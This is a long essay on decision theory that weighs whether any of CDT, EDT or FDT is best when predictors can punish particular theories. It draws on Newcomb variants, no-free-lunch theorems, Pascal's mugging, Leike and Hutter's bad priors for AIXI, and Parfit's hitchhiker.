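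Physical equivalence is harder to apply. The table treats two situations as different if one person's box is full and the other's is empty, or if the police have condemned one person and spared the other. If it were enough for the rules to be the same, both problems would pass. Either way, physical equivalence doesn't distinguish Newcomb's predictor from the mind police. The ultimatum game fails because naming $9 pays a rock but not a player who imitates it. Experiential equivalence doesn't exclude any of the five problems, but it does exclude Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where people who would leave the $1,000 see a million and others see an empty box.

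Epistemic equivalence excludes the diagonal problems, but it also excludes every other problem. We could weaken it to require only that people agree about what they will get if they take each act. This works well for the choice between $5 and $10, but in harder cases the result depends on how we interpret "if".

Suppose first that "if" means "on learning that I take this act", as in EDT. In Newcomb's problem, Fiona and Carl agree that people who take one box get $1 million and people who take both get $1,000, so they face the same problem. In Problem 1, a user of TDT thinks that if she takes both boxes, the simulated agent did so too and Box B is empty. Carl thinks that if he takes both boxes, Box B is still full, so they face different problems. This definition suits FDT's supporters, since it counts Newcomb's problem as fair and excludes the mind police and the diagonal problems. The results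 are the same when "if" means "if my decision procedure had this output", as in FDT.

Now suppose that "if" has its causal meaning, so that we change the act but keep the contents of the boxes fixed. In Newcomb's problem, Carl knows he will take both boxes and expects the opaque one to be empty, while Fiona expects hers to be full. They disagree about what taking one box would bring, so they face different problems. In Problem 1, everyone has worked out that the simulated agent took one box and that Box B is full. They all agree that taking both would bring $1,001,000, so they face the same problem. This reverses the earlier results, making the diagonal problem fair and Newcomb's problem unfair.

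Schwarz makes a similar complaint about the informal definition in *On Functional Decision Theory*, where he asks what it means for an outcome to "depend" only on the agent's behaviour. If it means evidential dependence, he thinks EDT will often outperform FDT in fair problems. If it means the kind of dependence we express with "would", causal decision theorists will answer that the outcome of Newcomb's problem also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Each side can therefore define fairness using its own theory of dependence.

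### Excusing the loser

Yudkowsky and Soares's idea of giving each theory its own version of an unfair problem works well for Problem 1. TDT users get $1 million when Omega simulates a TDT user, while CDT users get $1,000 in the counterpart where Omega simulates a CDT user. But an Omega that always simulates whichever theory the agent uses is effectively a Newcomb predictor, so a causal decision theorist who thinks Newcomb's problem is unfair will also think this comparison is unfair.

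The case where Omega tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a TDT user or a CDT user is less clear. Omega treats the two theories alike, so there is no discrimination for a counterpart to remove, yet CDT users average $1,000 more. The commenter on this case thought that "fair" and "unfair" were the wrong labels. The trouble with these problems is that one agent's best possible result may be worse than another's.

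Another commenter used the same distinction to explain what we can still learn from unfair problems. Suppose that Newcomb's predictor also gives every user of CDT a billion dollars, whatever they choose. TDT's users can't match that, but they should still leave with $1 million rather than $1,000. A theory passes this test if its users do as well as they can, even if another theory's users get more. TDT passes in Problem 1, and FDT passes in DP(FDT).

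Skalse considers this defence too, and compares the winner of DP(XDT) to someone who buys a winning lottery ticket. Buying the ticket was irrational even though it paid off. The comparison is imperfect because the buyer couldn't have known which ticket would win, whereas everyone in DP(XDT) has enough information to work out what is in the opaque box. The defence also faces a deeper difficulty. If XDT's follower is right to take the transparent box, we would hardly want to say that the rival is wrong to take the opaque one, so what is rational would depend on which theory a person follows. Skalse finds this peculiar and suspects it amounts to saying that the two people face different problems.

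In some ordinary cases, the right choice depends on who is choosing. A person with a nut allergy should refuse a cake that someone else should accept, because it would harm only the person with the allergy. By contrast, if XDT recommends the transparent box, the opaque box in front of its follower holds $2,000, and she would get the money if she took that box.

Requiring the agent's beliefs to be accurate helps CDT more than FDT. Suppose whoever sets up DP(CDT) decides whether to fill the opaque box based on what CDT permits for someone with the agent's beliefs. If the agent thinks the box is at least 50% likely to hold $2,000, CDT permits taking it, so it is empty. Otherwise CDT recommends the transparent box, so the opaque one is full. Her beliefs are inaccurate either way, so a CDT user with accurate beliefs never faces this problem.

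In DP(FDT), a user of FDT knows that FDT recommends the transparent box, so she can correctly conclude that the opaque box holds $2,000. She still takes the transparent box, because the opaque box would have been empty if FDT had recommended taking it. Her beliefs are accurate, and the payoffs depend only on which box people take. Read literally, Yudkowsky and Soares's definition makes this a fair problem that FDT loses.

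### "Why ain'cha rich?"

FDT's supporters assume that Newcomb's problem is fair. Causal decision theorists often deny this when asked why they aren't rich if they are so smart. In a 1978 paper, Allan Gibbard and William Harper answered that if a good predictor richly rewards the irrational acts it foresees, irrational people will get rich. Lewis defended CDT along similar lines in a short 1981 paper, "Why Ain'cha Rich?".

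James Joyce put the case for CDT more vividly in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999). In his version, which Greene quotes, a psychologist stops you on a Monday as you walk to the bank and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. The previous Friday, he paid $1 million into your account if he predicted that you would refuse the bill. Rachel takes it and finds nothing in her account. Irene refuses it and is a millionaire. Rachel can admit that she would like to be the kind of person who refuses and still think that Irene chose badly. She envies Irene's options, which were $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, when her own were nothing and $1,000.

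Yudkowsky and Soares reply that "this problem rewards irrationality" is a good explanation of a theory's success only when we already know that the theory is bad. Choosing alphabetically gives bad results in most problems, so we can dismiss its success with a predictor who rewards it. But whether taking one box is irrational is the point in dispute. They add that Newcomb's predictor rewards people for their predicted choice, however they reach it. People may not control which decision procedure they use, but they do control what they choose, and anyone who predictably takes one box gets the money.

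Greene agrees that the predictor rewards people it expects to take one box, not irrationality as such. A predictor that looked for irrationality would pose a very different problem. Greene reads Gibbard, Harper and Lewis as saying only that the rewarded act happens to be irrational. In that case, he thinks, they should accept that rational people end up worse off, without blaming the predictor to make that easier to accept.

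Rachel can accept all this, because her argument doesn't rely on the psychologist's motives. She says only that there was never more than $1,000 for her to get on Monday. Causal decision theorists support this by comparing Newcomb's problem with the smoking case. Rachel can't put money in her account by refusing a bill, just as a smoker can't get rid of a bad gene by refusing a cigarette.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the comparison with a thought experiment in which a user of CDT is offered two binding commitments. The first takes effect before the forecast and will make her take one box. The second takes effect before any cancer spreads and will make her give up smoking. She will eagerly accept the first, because it makes the million much more likely, and refuse the second, because it does nothing for her health. So a predictor differs from a gene even by CDT's standards. Rachel could agree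 but say that this shows only that she should have made a commitment by Friday.

Yudkowsky and Soares also defend the claim that Fiona can control what her decision function outputs, and with it the forecast. A function can have only one output for a given input, but a person in a deterministic world can also perform only one act. They argue that any principled objection to Fiona's kind of control would apply equally to Carl's control over his own acts. This is a good reply to someone who thinks determinism is a problem only for FDT. It is less effective against Rachel, who needs only the everyday distinction between taking a bill, which she can do on Monday, and changing what someone deposited on Friday.

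Gibbard and Harper also tried to refute the taunt about riches with a variant in which people look inside the opaque box before deciding whether to take the visible $1,000. Of a million people, 10,000 found $1 million, and all but 100 of those left the $1,000. The millionaires who left it explain that if they were the sort of person who would take it, they wouldn't be millionaires. Gibbard and Harper found this absurd, since these people already had the million, and concluded that the same argument must be faulty in Newcomb's original problem.

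The taunt also applies to users of EDT, since they would take the extra $1,000 in this variant too. Greene concludes that EDT isn't vindicated just because its users get rich in the original problem. FDT's supporters can use the taunt consistently, but only by accepting the conclusion that Gibbard and Harper found absurd, which is that people should leave the $1,000 behind even when they can see it.

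### What "more utility" means

MacAskill doubts that comparing how rich agents get is clear enough to support any theory. He says Yudkowsky and Soares use several different measures, including what people earn on average if they face a dilemma repeatedly, what followers of a theory tend to earn in practice, and what an agent would get in possible worlds other than her own. He thinks they most often mean that an agent who runs FDT will get the most utility over her lifetime.

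That tests procedures for making decisions, whereas MacAskill takes CDT and EDT to be standards for judging acts. In chess, the standard of success is checkmate. Rules such as not bringing the queen out too early help players achieve it, but they aren't a rival standard.

The best procedure also depends on what the world is like. Yudkowsky and Soares say it would be strange if people had to hide textbooks on the correct decision theory from their loved ones, in case their loved ones followed it and did worse. MacAskill replies that he would want his child to use different theories in different worlds. If long-dead predictors had filled her opaque boxes, he would hope that she used EDT or FDT if he didn't know what was inside, but CDT if he knew and she didn't. If people burned users of FDT at the stake, he would hope that she used anything else. In reality, he wouldn't want anyone to use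 any of the three theories all the time, because no brain could do the calculations, and he thinks the best procedure would be a collection of rough rules.

MacAskill objects to restricting the claim to fair problems because nobody has defined that class or explained why it is interesting. He also thinks that counting Newcomb's problem as a success for FDT begs the question, since causal decision theorists say that taking both boxes has the higher expected utility. This second objection goes a little too far, because both sides agree that one-boxers leave with more money and disagree about whether that is a reason to take one box.

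Abram Demski, who had commented on a draft, replied that UDT provides an exact measure. It evaluates a policy by its expected utility under the agent's prior, the probabilities she assigns before observing anything. MacAskill had objected that this gives silly advice about sandwiches. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado to hummus, but tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. By your prior, avocado is the better choice. Demski answered that the prior should evaluate whole policies, and that "eat whichever I turn out to like" beats "eat avocado whatever happens". With sandwiches, the best policy by the prior also gives the best choice after tasting. In Bomb and in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the best policy by the prior requires a different choice from the one that is best given what the agent has observed.

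Demski also thinks that nobody should pose a decision problem without saying how agents get into it. The description of Bomb implies that people who would take the left box almost always find it empty, so Demski thinks we should judge a policy by how it does across all the ways things could have gone, not just the one where there is a bomb. In the comments under *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz says that we should instead ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, no matter how those problems came about. He thinks that selfish users of CDT generally do better on that test than selfish users of FDT, but admits that he can't prove his test is the better one.

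Demski's measure is precise, but it doesn't settle which theory is best. UDT does well by that measure because it recommends whatever policy scores highest by the prior, just as CDT does well if we measure the causal effects of each act at the time of choice. Demski adds that his measure doesn't yet cover games with several players, or uncertainty about the results of calculations. The diagonal problems depend on calculating what a theory recommends, so they are among the cases where the measure is least clear.

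### Drawing the class to fit the winner

Any theory can win if we define "fair" after choosing a favourite theory. For example, if a problem counts as fair only when the best option comes first in the alphabet, then choosing alphabetically is unbeaten in fair problems. Schwarz suspects FDT's supporters of something like this. He can vaguely see a reading of their definition on which FDT's users do better over the long run in many, but not all, fair problems. He thinks this reading is peculiar and tailored to FDT.

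Even a sensible class of problems can make a theory's victory almost automatic. If payoffs depend only on the act, nobody can do better than an agent who knows each act's payoff and picks the highest. If payoffs depend on acts and forecasts, nobody can do better than an agent who knows each disposition's payoff and has the best one. Most of the argument for CDT or FDT then lies in the choice of class. The only way to beat such an agent is to keep her from using the knowledge she needs. In DP(XDT), for example, a follower of XDT can't both know what is in the boxes and take the better one, because then XDT would have recommended that box and its contents would have been different.

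The ultimatum game against a user of LDT led to an argument about circularity in the comments on *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational*. One commenter said the game isn't fair because the opponent cares how a player decided to name $9. The post's author replied that if playing against LDT isn't a fair problem, then LDT shouldn't count as a fair agent. The author compared calling LDT the best theory for fair problems to calling a hare the best racer in a tortoise-only race because it can beat all the tortoises.

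The author made this precise with a rule that applies to problems and agents alike. The class of allowed problems can be anything, but an agent is allowed only if playing against it is an allowed problem. As long as the $1 and $9 rocks are allowed, the post's earlier proof still shows that every allowed agent does worse than one of the rocks in some allowed problem. LDT avoids this result only because it isn't an allowed agent.

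The commenter doesn't have to accept this rule. We can ask how well a theory handles a class of problems without requiring its users to belong to that class. But excluding opponents who care how a player reasons would also exclude games in which LDT users cooperate only with players who reason as they do, and this cooperation is one of the things LDT's supporters like about the theory.

A better answer to the charge of circularity is to justify the rules of the test without mentioning the theories being tested. Greene tries to do this, starting from the idea that if we fix people's goals and remove differences in ability, belief and luck, the people who still tend to do best are the most rational. It would be odd if rationality held people back, as false beliefs and bad luck do. A good test therefore gives everyone accurate beliefs and unlimited thinking power, just as a drug trial controls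 for other things that affect patients' health.

Greene also requires that the conditions for reward and punishment make no essential reference to the theory an agent uses. If a demon kills everyone who uses CDT, this isn't evidence that CDT is ineffective. We wouldn't conclude that a flu treatment was worse than a placebo if someone had poisoned all the patients who received the treatment and nobody else.

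These rules don't seem tailored to FDT, because they exclude some problems in which its users do well. Greene's test begins when an agent can first adopt a theory. If the predictor made its forecast before she was born, adopting a theory can't causally affect the forecast, so the problem tests whatever produced her rather than how rationally she decides. FDT's supporters would still count it as a fair test, as long as the predictor had modelled her accurately.

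But Greene's rules don't exclude the diagonal problems, whose payoffs don't depend on which theory the person choosing a box uses. Greene suspects that no theory does best in every suitable test, but leaves the question open. His account doesn't need such a theory, because it treats a theory as a better guide to rational choice to the extent that its users do better in the problems we are studying.

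## What follows from the fact that every theory loses somewhere

If we rank theories by how well their users do over a range of problems, as Greene does, a single defeat can't settle the ranking, so one theory can be better than another even if every theory has a problem that defeats it. Suppose Anna and Ben each choose between $10 and $5 every day for a year. Anna takes the larger sum. Ben takes whichever option comes first in the alphabet, which is the larger sum half the time. Once in the year, police who dislike Anna's theory fine her $100, and once, police who dislike Ben's theory fine him $100. Each theory loses to the other when its user is fined, but Anna ends the year with $3,550 and Ben with about $2,640.

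### What a no-free-lunch theorem requires

The best-known no-free-lunch theorem is about search. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider algorithms that look for the best value of an unknown function *f*. There are finitely many places to look and finitely many possible values. An algorithm looks at one new place at a time, and can use what it has found to decide where to look next. Let *d* be the list of values it has found after *m* looks. Then for any two algorithms A and B:

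Σ P(d | f, m, A) = Σ P(d | f, m, B)

Both sums include every possible function *f* exactly once. So if all functions are equally likely, A and B have the same chance of finding any given list of values, which makes them equally good by any measure that depends only on that list.

For example, suppose each of three boxes either holds a coin or is empty, which makes eight possible arrangements, and a searcher may open two boxes. She could always open boxes 1 and 2, or she could open box 1 and let its contents decide whether she opens box 2 or box 3 next. Whatever rule she uses, both boxes she opens hold coins in two of the arrangements, only the first does in two, only the second does in two, and neither does in two. In an earlier report, *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search*, Wolpert and Macready concluded that if search algorithm A beats algorithm B on some functions, then, loosely speaking,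 B beats A on exactly as many others.

The equality depends on how we weight the functions. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, report that when the functions in a set are equally likely, all algorithms do equally well on average only if the set is *closed under permutation*, meaning that shuffling any function's values among the places gives a function that is also in the set. Few sets meet this condition. Of the 255 non-empty sets we can form from the eight arrangements of coins, only 15 do. If the coins are never in box 3, for instance, the searcher should not open box 3.

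Functions can also have unequal weights. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) explains that algorithms then perform equally well on average only if shuffling a function's values among its inputs never changes its weight.

### What the punishing predictors show

Let V(T, P) be the average payoff to users of theory T in problem P. The mind police and the diagonal problems show that for every theory T, there are a problem P and a rival theory T′ such that

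V(T′, P) > V(T, P)

A no-free-lunch theorem would instead have to show that for any two theories T and T′, and some weights w(P) that we have reason to accept,

Σ w(P) × V(T, P) = Σ w(P) × V(T′, P)

The inequality holds for Anna and Ben, but the equation doesn't. The inequality shows only that no theory dominates all the others, meaning that none does at least as well as every rival in every problem.

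Every theory loses somewhere, but this is a weak result, because dominance can't separate good theories from terrible ones once we allow every problem. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this for agents that act in an unknown environment and receive rewards. A *policy* fixes what such an agent does after every possible history. It is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. If we allow every computable environment, every policy is Pareto optimal, although Hutter had earlier called Pareto optimality a necessary condition for an agent that aims to be optimal, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002).

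Their proof uses "buddy environments". Suppose that some rival seems to dominate a policy. After some history, the two policies first choose differently. Leike and Hutter construct an environment that leads both agents to that point, then gives the maximum reward forever to an agent that makes the policy's choice and nothing to any other agent. The policy beats its rival in that environment, so the rival doesn't dominate it. The environment responds only to an agent's acts, so it needs no information about how the agent decides.

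Doing nothing is therefore a Pareto optimal policy, and so is hitting oneself with a hammer. The predictor that sends only alphabetical choosers to Heaven likewise keeps alphabetical choice from being dominated by any other decision theory. To say that such a theory is worse than FDT or CDT, we have to weigh its wins against its losses.

### What would make the theories equal

In the search theorem, nobody knows what is in the boxes. In most decision problems, the agent knows what each act will bring, so a uniform average doesn't make all theories equal. Suppose that each of two buttons pays either $1 or nothing, and that all four combinations are equally likely. Someone who can't see the payoffs averages 50 cents, whichever button she presses. If she can see them, she averages 75 cents by picking the higher payoff and 25 cents by picking the lower one. Shuffling the payoffs between the buttons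 doesn't change those last two averages, because she can still see where the payoffs are.

To make two theories equal, we have to shuffle payoffs between the *theories*. We could match every police force that punishes users of FDT with another of the same weight that rewards them by the same amount. If we were comparing only FDT and CDT, we could instead match it with a force of the same weight that punishes users of CDT by the same amount. But we would also need to balance every other problem in which the theories get different payoffs, including Newcomb's.

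Simply reversing Newcomb's rule doesn't do this. If the predictor put the million in the opaque box for people it expected to take both, users of FDT would take both too, and everyone would get $1,001,000. A variant of drnickbone's first problem works better. Let Box A hold $999,000, and let Omega put $1 million in Box B if a simulated user of FDT takes only Box B. Users of FDT take Box B and get $1 million, while users of CDT take both boxes and get $1,999,000. CDT's lead here is exactly as large as FDT's lead in Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. But EDT's users do well in both:

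| | Newcomb's problem | Omega simulates a user of FDT | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDT | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| CDT | $1,000 | $1,999,000 | $2,000,000 |
| EDT | $1,000,000 | $1,999,000 | $2,999,000 |

We have made FDT and CDT equal and put EDT $999,000 ahead. We could add a predictor that fines users of EDT $999,000, but then we would need to check every other theory and every other problem. We can describe a set of problems on which all the theories do equally well, but the fact that each theory has some predictor that punishes it gives us no reason to think that agents face such a set.

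A commenter on LessWrong suggested data compression as a model for decision theory. No lossless compression program can shrink every file, but one program can be better than another on the files people have. The commenter's example was bzip2, which compresses almost any file more than gzip does, although it needs more computation. Likewise, we shouldn't expect a decision theory to be perfect for every input, only better than others over a sensible range of inputs.

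Another reader objected that improving a decision theory doesn't mean rearranging a fixed stock of good and bad decisions, a flaw the commenter had by then noticed too. Compression does involve a fixed stock. There are 1,024 files of exactly ten bits and only 1,023 shorter ones, counting the empty file, so a program can't give each ten-bit file its own shorter replacement. If it shortens some files, it has to lengthen others. But an agent who starts choosing the higher-paying button doesn't have to choose worse anywhere else. The commenter's practical advice still holds, since it is reasonable to ask which theory does better on the problems we expect.

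### Weighing police against Newcomb problems

Suppose that an agent will face one problem drawn at random. With probability *n* it is Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. With probability *f* it is a visit from mind police who punish FDT, and with probability *c* a visit from mind police who punish CDT. In all other problems, the two theories do equally well. Each punishment costs *L*, in dollars, and nobody can escape it. Users of FDT get $999,000 more than users of CDT in Newcomb's problem, so their average lead is

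999,000n + (c − f)L

FDT does better on average when this is positive. If the two police forces are equally common, c − f is zero and their punishments cancel out, however harsh they are. FDT then does better if there is any chance of a Newcomb problem.

Now suppose that the police punish only FDT, so that c = 0, and that each punishment costs $10 million. FDT does better only if n/f is more than 10,000,000/999,000, or about 10.01, so its users need slightly more than ten Newcomb problems for every visit from the police.

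| n | f | c | FDT's average lead when L = $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1% | $99,900 |
| 10% | 1% | 0 | −$100 |
| 11% | 1% | 0 | $9,890 |
| 10% | 1% | 2% | $199,900 |

FDT's users have a smaller lead in Newcomb's problem when the predictor is less accurate. At 60% accuracy the lead falls to $199,000, and they would need just over fifty Newcomb problems to make up for each visit from the police.

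Causal decision theorists who don't judge theories by earnings can ignore these figures. But anyone who uses the mind police to argue that no theory is best is judging theories by how their users fare, and so has to address n, f and c.

### Punishments without limit

By the formula, CDT does better than FDT whenever f is even slightly greater than c and L is large enough. Suppose n is 10%, the chance of meeting police who punish FDT is one in a trillion, and no police punish CDT. Then CDT does better once the punishment costs more than about 10¹⁷ dollars. No fine could be that large, but if L measures utility, someone might say that an eternity of torture is at least that bad.

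But we could say the same about police who punish CDT. If their chance of turning up is two in a trillion instead of zero, the result reverses, and by a wider margin the larger L is. The comparison then depends on the difference between two tiny probabilities that nobody knows how to estimate. Making the punishments infinite doesn't help, because if both police forces have any chance of turning up, both theories have an expected utility of minus infinity, and we can't subtract one from the other.

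An endless series of finite punishments can be just as bad. Suppose that there are police forces with probabilities of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, and that they impose punishments of 4, 8, 16 and so on. Each force then takes one unit from its victims on average. If the forces alternate between punishing FDT and punishing CDT, starting with FDT, FDT's lead from them switches between −1 and 0 forever. If we count the same forces in a different order, with two that punish CDT for every one that punishes FDT, we never run out of either kind, and FDT's lead grows without limit. Reversing that ratio makes CDT's lead grow without limit instead.

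Philosophers know this kind of difficulty as Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a mugger without a weapon talks Pascal into handing over his wallet by promising him an enormous reward later. There are several ways to resist, all of which cost something:

- **Put a limit on utility.** If no punishment can cost more than a billion units and n is 10%, police who punish only FDT can't put CDT ahead unless their chance is at least about one in ten thousand. But someone whose utility is bounded will, at some point, hardly care whether a disaster becomes a thousand times larger.
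- **Ignore very small probabilities.** An agent could disregard any danger with a chance below one in a billion. But a real danger of one in a thousand might come from two million different predictors, each too unlikely to count, and she would disregard them all.
- **Require probabilities to fall faster than punishments grow.** The sums then come out finite. But it is hard to say why the world should be like this. A preference for simple hypotheses doesn't guarantee it, because a short phrase such as "ten to the power of ten billion" describes an enormous punishment, and a few extra words reduce the probability much less than they increase the punishment.

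Whichever of these is right, remote punishments shouldn't decide between FDT and CDT. We can just as easily imagine someone who inflicts 10¹⁷ units of suffering on people who tie their left shoe first. If a bare possibility of this kind were enough to reject a decision theory, it would also be enough to reject any habit. The problem is how we are handling tiny probabilities and huge stakes. But if someone had begun to hunt users of FDT, we would have evidence that f was greater than c, and it would be reasonable to count the danger like any other.

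### Forecasters have the same problem

The study of induction, which is reasoning from what we have observed to what we haven't, has a very similar argument. Suppose a computer program, the forecaster, predicts each digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s before it appears. We can defeat it with a second program that runs the forecaster on the sequence so far and then writes whichever digit the forecaster didn't predict. The forecaster is then wrong every time, even though another forecaster could be right every time by copying the second program's calculations. Hilary Putnam published an argument of this kind in 1963, and Shane Legg proved related results about computable predictors in 2006.

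This construction is diagonal in the same way as DP(XDT), yet it would be strange to conclude that no forecasting method is better than another. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, accept that no learning algorithm does well in every situation where some algorithm does. But they think nobody has justified the separate claim, often confused with the first, that all learning algorithms are equivalent.

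Results by Gordon Belot show how much the two claims differ. For several kinds of forecaster and several standards of success, he proved that for any forecaster, another one succeeds everywhere the first does and in some other situations too. So there are better and better forecasters, but no best one. He also proved that every forecaster has an "evil twin", which succeeds only where the original fails. A forecaster can therefore have an evil twin and still be much better than many other forecasters.

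The argument for equivalence uses a uniform average. In Sterkenburg and Grünwald's example, someone predicts each morning whether her oatmeal will be tasty, based only on the mornings before. Over three days, there are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Each rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. If all eight histories are equally likely, every rule is wrong half the time on average, including the rule that predicts bad oatmeal after tasty oatmeal.

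But anyone who gives all histories the same probability has already assumed that the past is no guide to the future. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) point out in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* that after a thousand years of blue skies, such a person would think a green sky as likely tomorrow as a blue one. David Wolpert, who proved the first of these theorems about learning, replied that people who prefer another distribution have to justify it. He also argued that if we average over all possible distributions, the uniform one is typical. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this only moves the assumption up a level, and that Wolpert has to justify his uniform distribution as much as others have to justify theirs.

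Lattimore and Hutter propose a prior based on Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler hypotheses. They measure a pattern's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and each extra bit in a program halves its contribution to the pattern's probability. A string of a million ones has a short description, whereas a record of a million coin tosses usually has no description much shorter than itself. Suppose an algorithm has to label many items with 0 or 1, and every label so far has been 1. The simplest hypothesis, that every label is 1, keeps a substantial probability however many items there are, while the probability of each specific exception shrinks towards zero as the number of items grows. An algorithm that guesses 1 will therefore do better than chance.

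This is enough to avoid the theorem's conclusion, but Lattimore and Hutter call their result "extremely weak" because it shows only that some algorithm is wrong less than half the time. They also note that some non-uniform priors still make all algorithms equal. A preference for simplicity doesn't refute the diagonal argument either. The ideal forecaster based on the simplicity prior makes only a limited number of mistakes on any sequence that a program can produce, but no program can carry out its calculations, and any program that approximates it fails on some sequence.

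Sterkenburg and Grünwald prefer a more modest defence, which suits decision theory well. Wolpert treats a learning algorithm only as a rule that turns data into conclusions. Many standard algorithms also need a *model*, a set of hypotheses that the user thinks worth considering. We can then ask whether the algorithm does as well as possible given the model, without showing that it would succeed in every possible world.

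A decision theory also relies on its user's beliefs. Nobody should blame CDT or FDT when a user drinks petrol because she wrongly believes it is gin. This answers the complaint that every theory does badly in some environment its users misunderstand. It doesn't cover the mind police or DP(FDT), where users of the losing theory may understand their situation perfectly, so we still need weights for those cases.

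### A prior over predictors

We could weight predictors as Lattimore and Hutter weight patterns, by the length of the shortest program that describes them. This would probably favour Newcomb's predictor over the mind police, whose program has to include a description of the theory they punish. If the police's program is 20 bits longer, they get about a millionth of the weight of Newcomb's predictor. Police who punish only FDT would then have to take more than about a trillion dollars from each victim to put CDT ahead.

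The figure of 20 bits is only an illustration, and nobody can replace it with a real one while FDT lacks a full formal definition. Police who punish a more complicated theory need a longer program to recognise it, so under this method they are less likely to exist. If FDT takes one more bit to describe than CDT, police who punish CDT are twice as likely as police who punish FDT. A theory could therefore improve its position by adding pointless clauses to its definition, which seems a poor reason to think it is a better theory.

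The length of a program also depends on the programming language. For forecasting, this matters little in the long run, because changing the language adds at most a fixed number of mistakes. Leike and Hutter show that agents that act have no such guarantee. They study AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the acts with the highest expected reward. An unlucky choice of language can make it behave very badly.

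Leike and Hutter's main example works like a threat from the mind police. It starts with any computable policy π, however foolish, and any small number ε. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. They add to the agent's prior an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows π, but sends it to "hell", where the reward is 0 forever, once it does anything else. They weight this environment so that its probability is 1/(1 + ε) as long as the agent has followed π. Departing from π is then worth at most ε/(1 + ε), because the agent can get a reward only if it isn't in this environment. If the agent expects more than ε from following π, it will keep following π.

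With ε = 0.01, the agent is about 99% sure that it will go to hell if it disobeys. It will stay with a policy that brings 2% of the maximum reward, even if disobeying would really bring 100%. It never discovers its mistake, because the special environment looks exactly like the ordinary one while the agent obeys. A forecaster with a bad prior finds out each day whether it was right, but this agent would have to disobey to find out. Rewards are bounded here, so a limit on utility isn't enough to protect an agent from imaginary punishers. The agent also needs a prior that gives them little weight.

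Anyone who can choose the prior can therefore choose which policy does best on average, or nearly so. Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy, including doing nothing, some version of the simplicity prior makes that policy almost the best on average. We might rule out priors based on languages in which strange environments have very short programs, but we would have to measure "short" in some other language, and they point out that we would still have to choose that language. They would call the languages behind their bad priors unnatural, but they know of no successful definition of a natural one.

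If the weights in the prior are an agent's own degrees of belief, which theory is best on average can differ from one agent to the next. Someone who fears police who punish FDT can reasonably favor a different theory from someone who doesn't. Wolpert seems to have thought of his weights as objective chances, which we could derive from physics if we knew enough. Sterkenburg and Grünwald see little reason to believe that the universe has such a distribution over learning problems, and there is no more reason to believe that it has one over predictors.

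Casper thought that choosing source code was a hard question about priors, but no longer a philosophical one. The reader who had suggested a no-free-lunch theorem agreed that we could make progress by asking which predictors we expect to meet, how often, and what they would gain. But this reader suspected something narrower than Casper's slogan, namely that in our universe, where others can exploit an agent's beliefs about who is predicting her, FDT might gain in a few rare cases and lose as much elsewhere. Unlike the uniform average, this is a claim about the world that evidence about actual predictors could support or undermine.

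## Whether such predictors exist in practice

The reader who debated Casper doubted FDT because of the predictors in our own universe, not because of the mind police. This reader thought CDT works very well in worlds where agents know the consequences of all their actions, and FDT in worlds where agents know how closely their decisions are tied to other events, even if they don't know why. The reader doubted that our world is much like the second kind, because forecasts here come from other agents with their own interests. Someone who knows that others are forecasting her can gain by misleading them, and the forecasters can gain by exaggerating their accuracy.

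### A ride out of the desert

The reader's examples are versions of a case called Parfit's hitchhiker. You are stuck in a desert with no money on you. A driver who is very good at reading faces will take you to town, but only if he expects you to pay him $50 when you get there.

A selfish user of CDT would keep her money once she reached town, because paying would then gain her nothing. The driver sees this in her face and leaves her in the desert. He would also leave a user of EDT, because in town she would already know that she was safe, and paying would give her no good news. A user of FDT would pay, because the driver's forecast depends on what her decision procedure outputs, so she gets the ride. Like Newcomb's predictor, the driver forecasts what people will do, whatever theory they use, so he would also take someone who would pay out of gratitude or habit.

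Most real drivers can't read faces nearly so well. In the comments on *The Dick Kick’em Paradox*, the post's author describes a driver who can't read minds at all, and who takes people to the village because most people in that position tell the truth. A user of CDT gets the ride and keeps her $50, and the author counts this as a loss for FDT. Another commenter replied that FDT recommends paying only if the driver's decision depends on what the passenger will do. If she can't tell which kind of driver she has met, she should pay when

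P(the driver is reading her) × (value of getting home) > value of the fare

If getting home is worth $1 million to her, she should pay the $50 as long as this probability is above one in 20,000. She will then sometimes pay a driver who would have taken her anyway. But if one driver in a hundred reads faces perfectly and the other 99 take everyone, a user of CDT has a 99% chance of saving $50 and a 1% chance of never getting home. On average, a user of FDT is $9,950 better off.

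An agent can also try to fool a predictor. Suppose someone facing Newcomb's boxes could pretend that she will take one box and then take both. She thinks this would fool the predictor with probability X. If she sincerely intended to take one box, she thinks the predictor would recognize this with probability Y. Pretending is worth 1,000,000X + 1,000 and sincerity is worth 1,000,000Y, so she should be sincere only if Y exceeds X by more than 0.001. If the predictor is an ordinary person, a skilled liar may be as convincing as an honest person, and then she should take both boxes. If the predictor runs an accurate simulation of her, X is close to zero.

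Weak predictors make the difference between CDT and FDT smaller, but they don't remove it. If a passenger's life depends on getting a ride, whether she would pay the driver matters even if he can predict this only slightly better than chance.

### Traps, rescues and charity

The reader under Casper's post imagined three kinds of predictor that might find someone in the desert.

Predictor Alpha strands people in the desert and then offers them a ride in return for a tenth of their income every year. It never strands a user of CDT, because she wouldn't pay once she was safe. A user of FDT will pay if she doesn't know that Alpha stranded her. If she does know, she will refuse, and Alpha can foresee this, so it leaves her alone. Alpha therefore has a strong reason to pose as an innocent driver, which the reader thinks is easier than forecasting who will pay.

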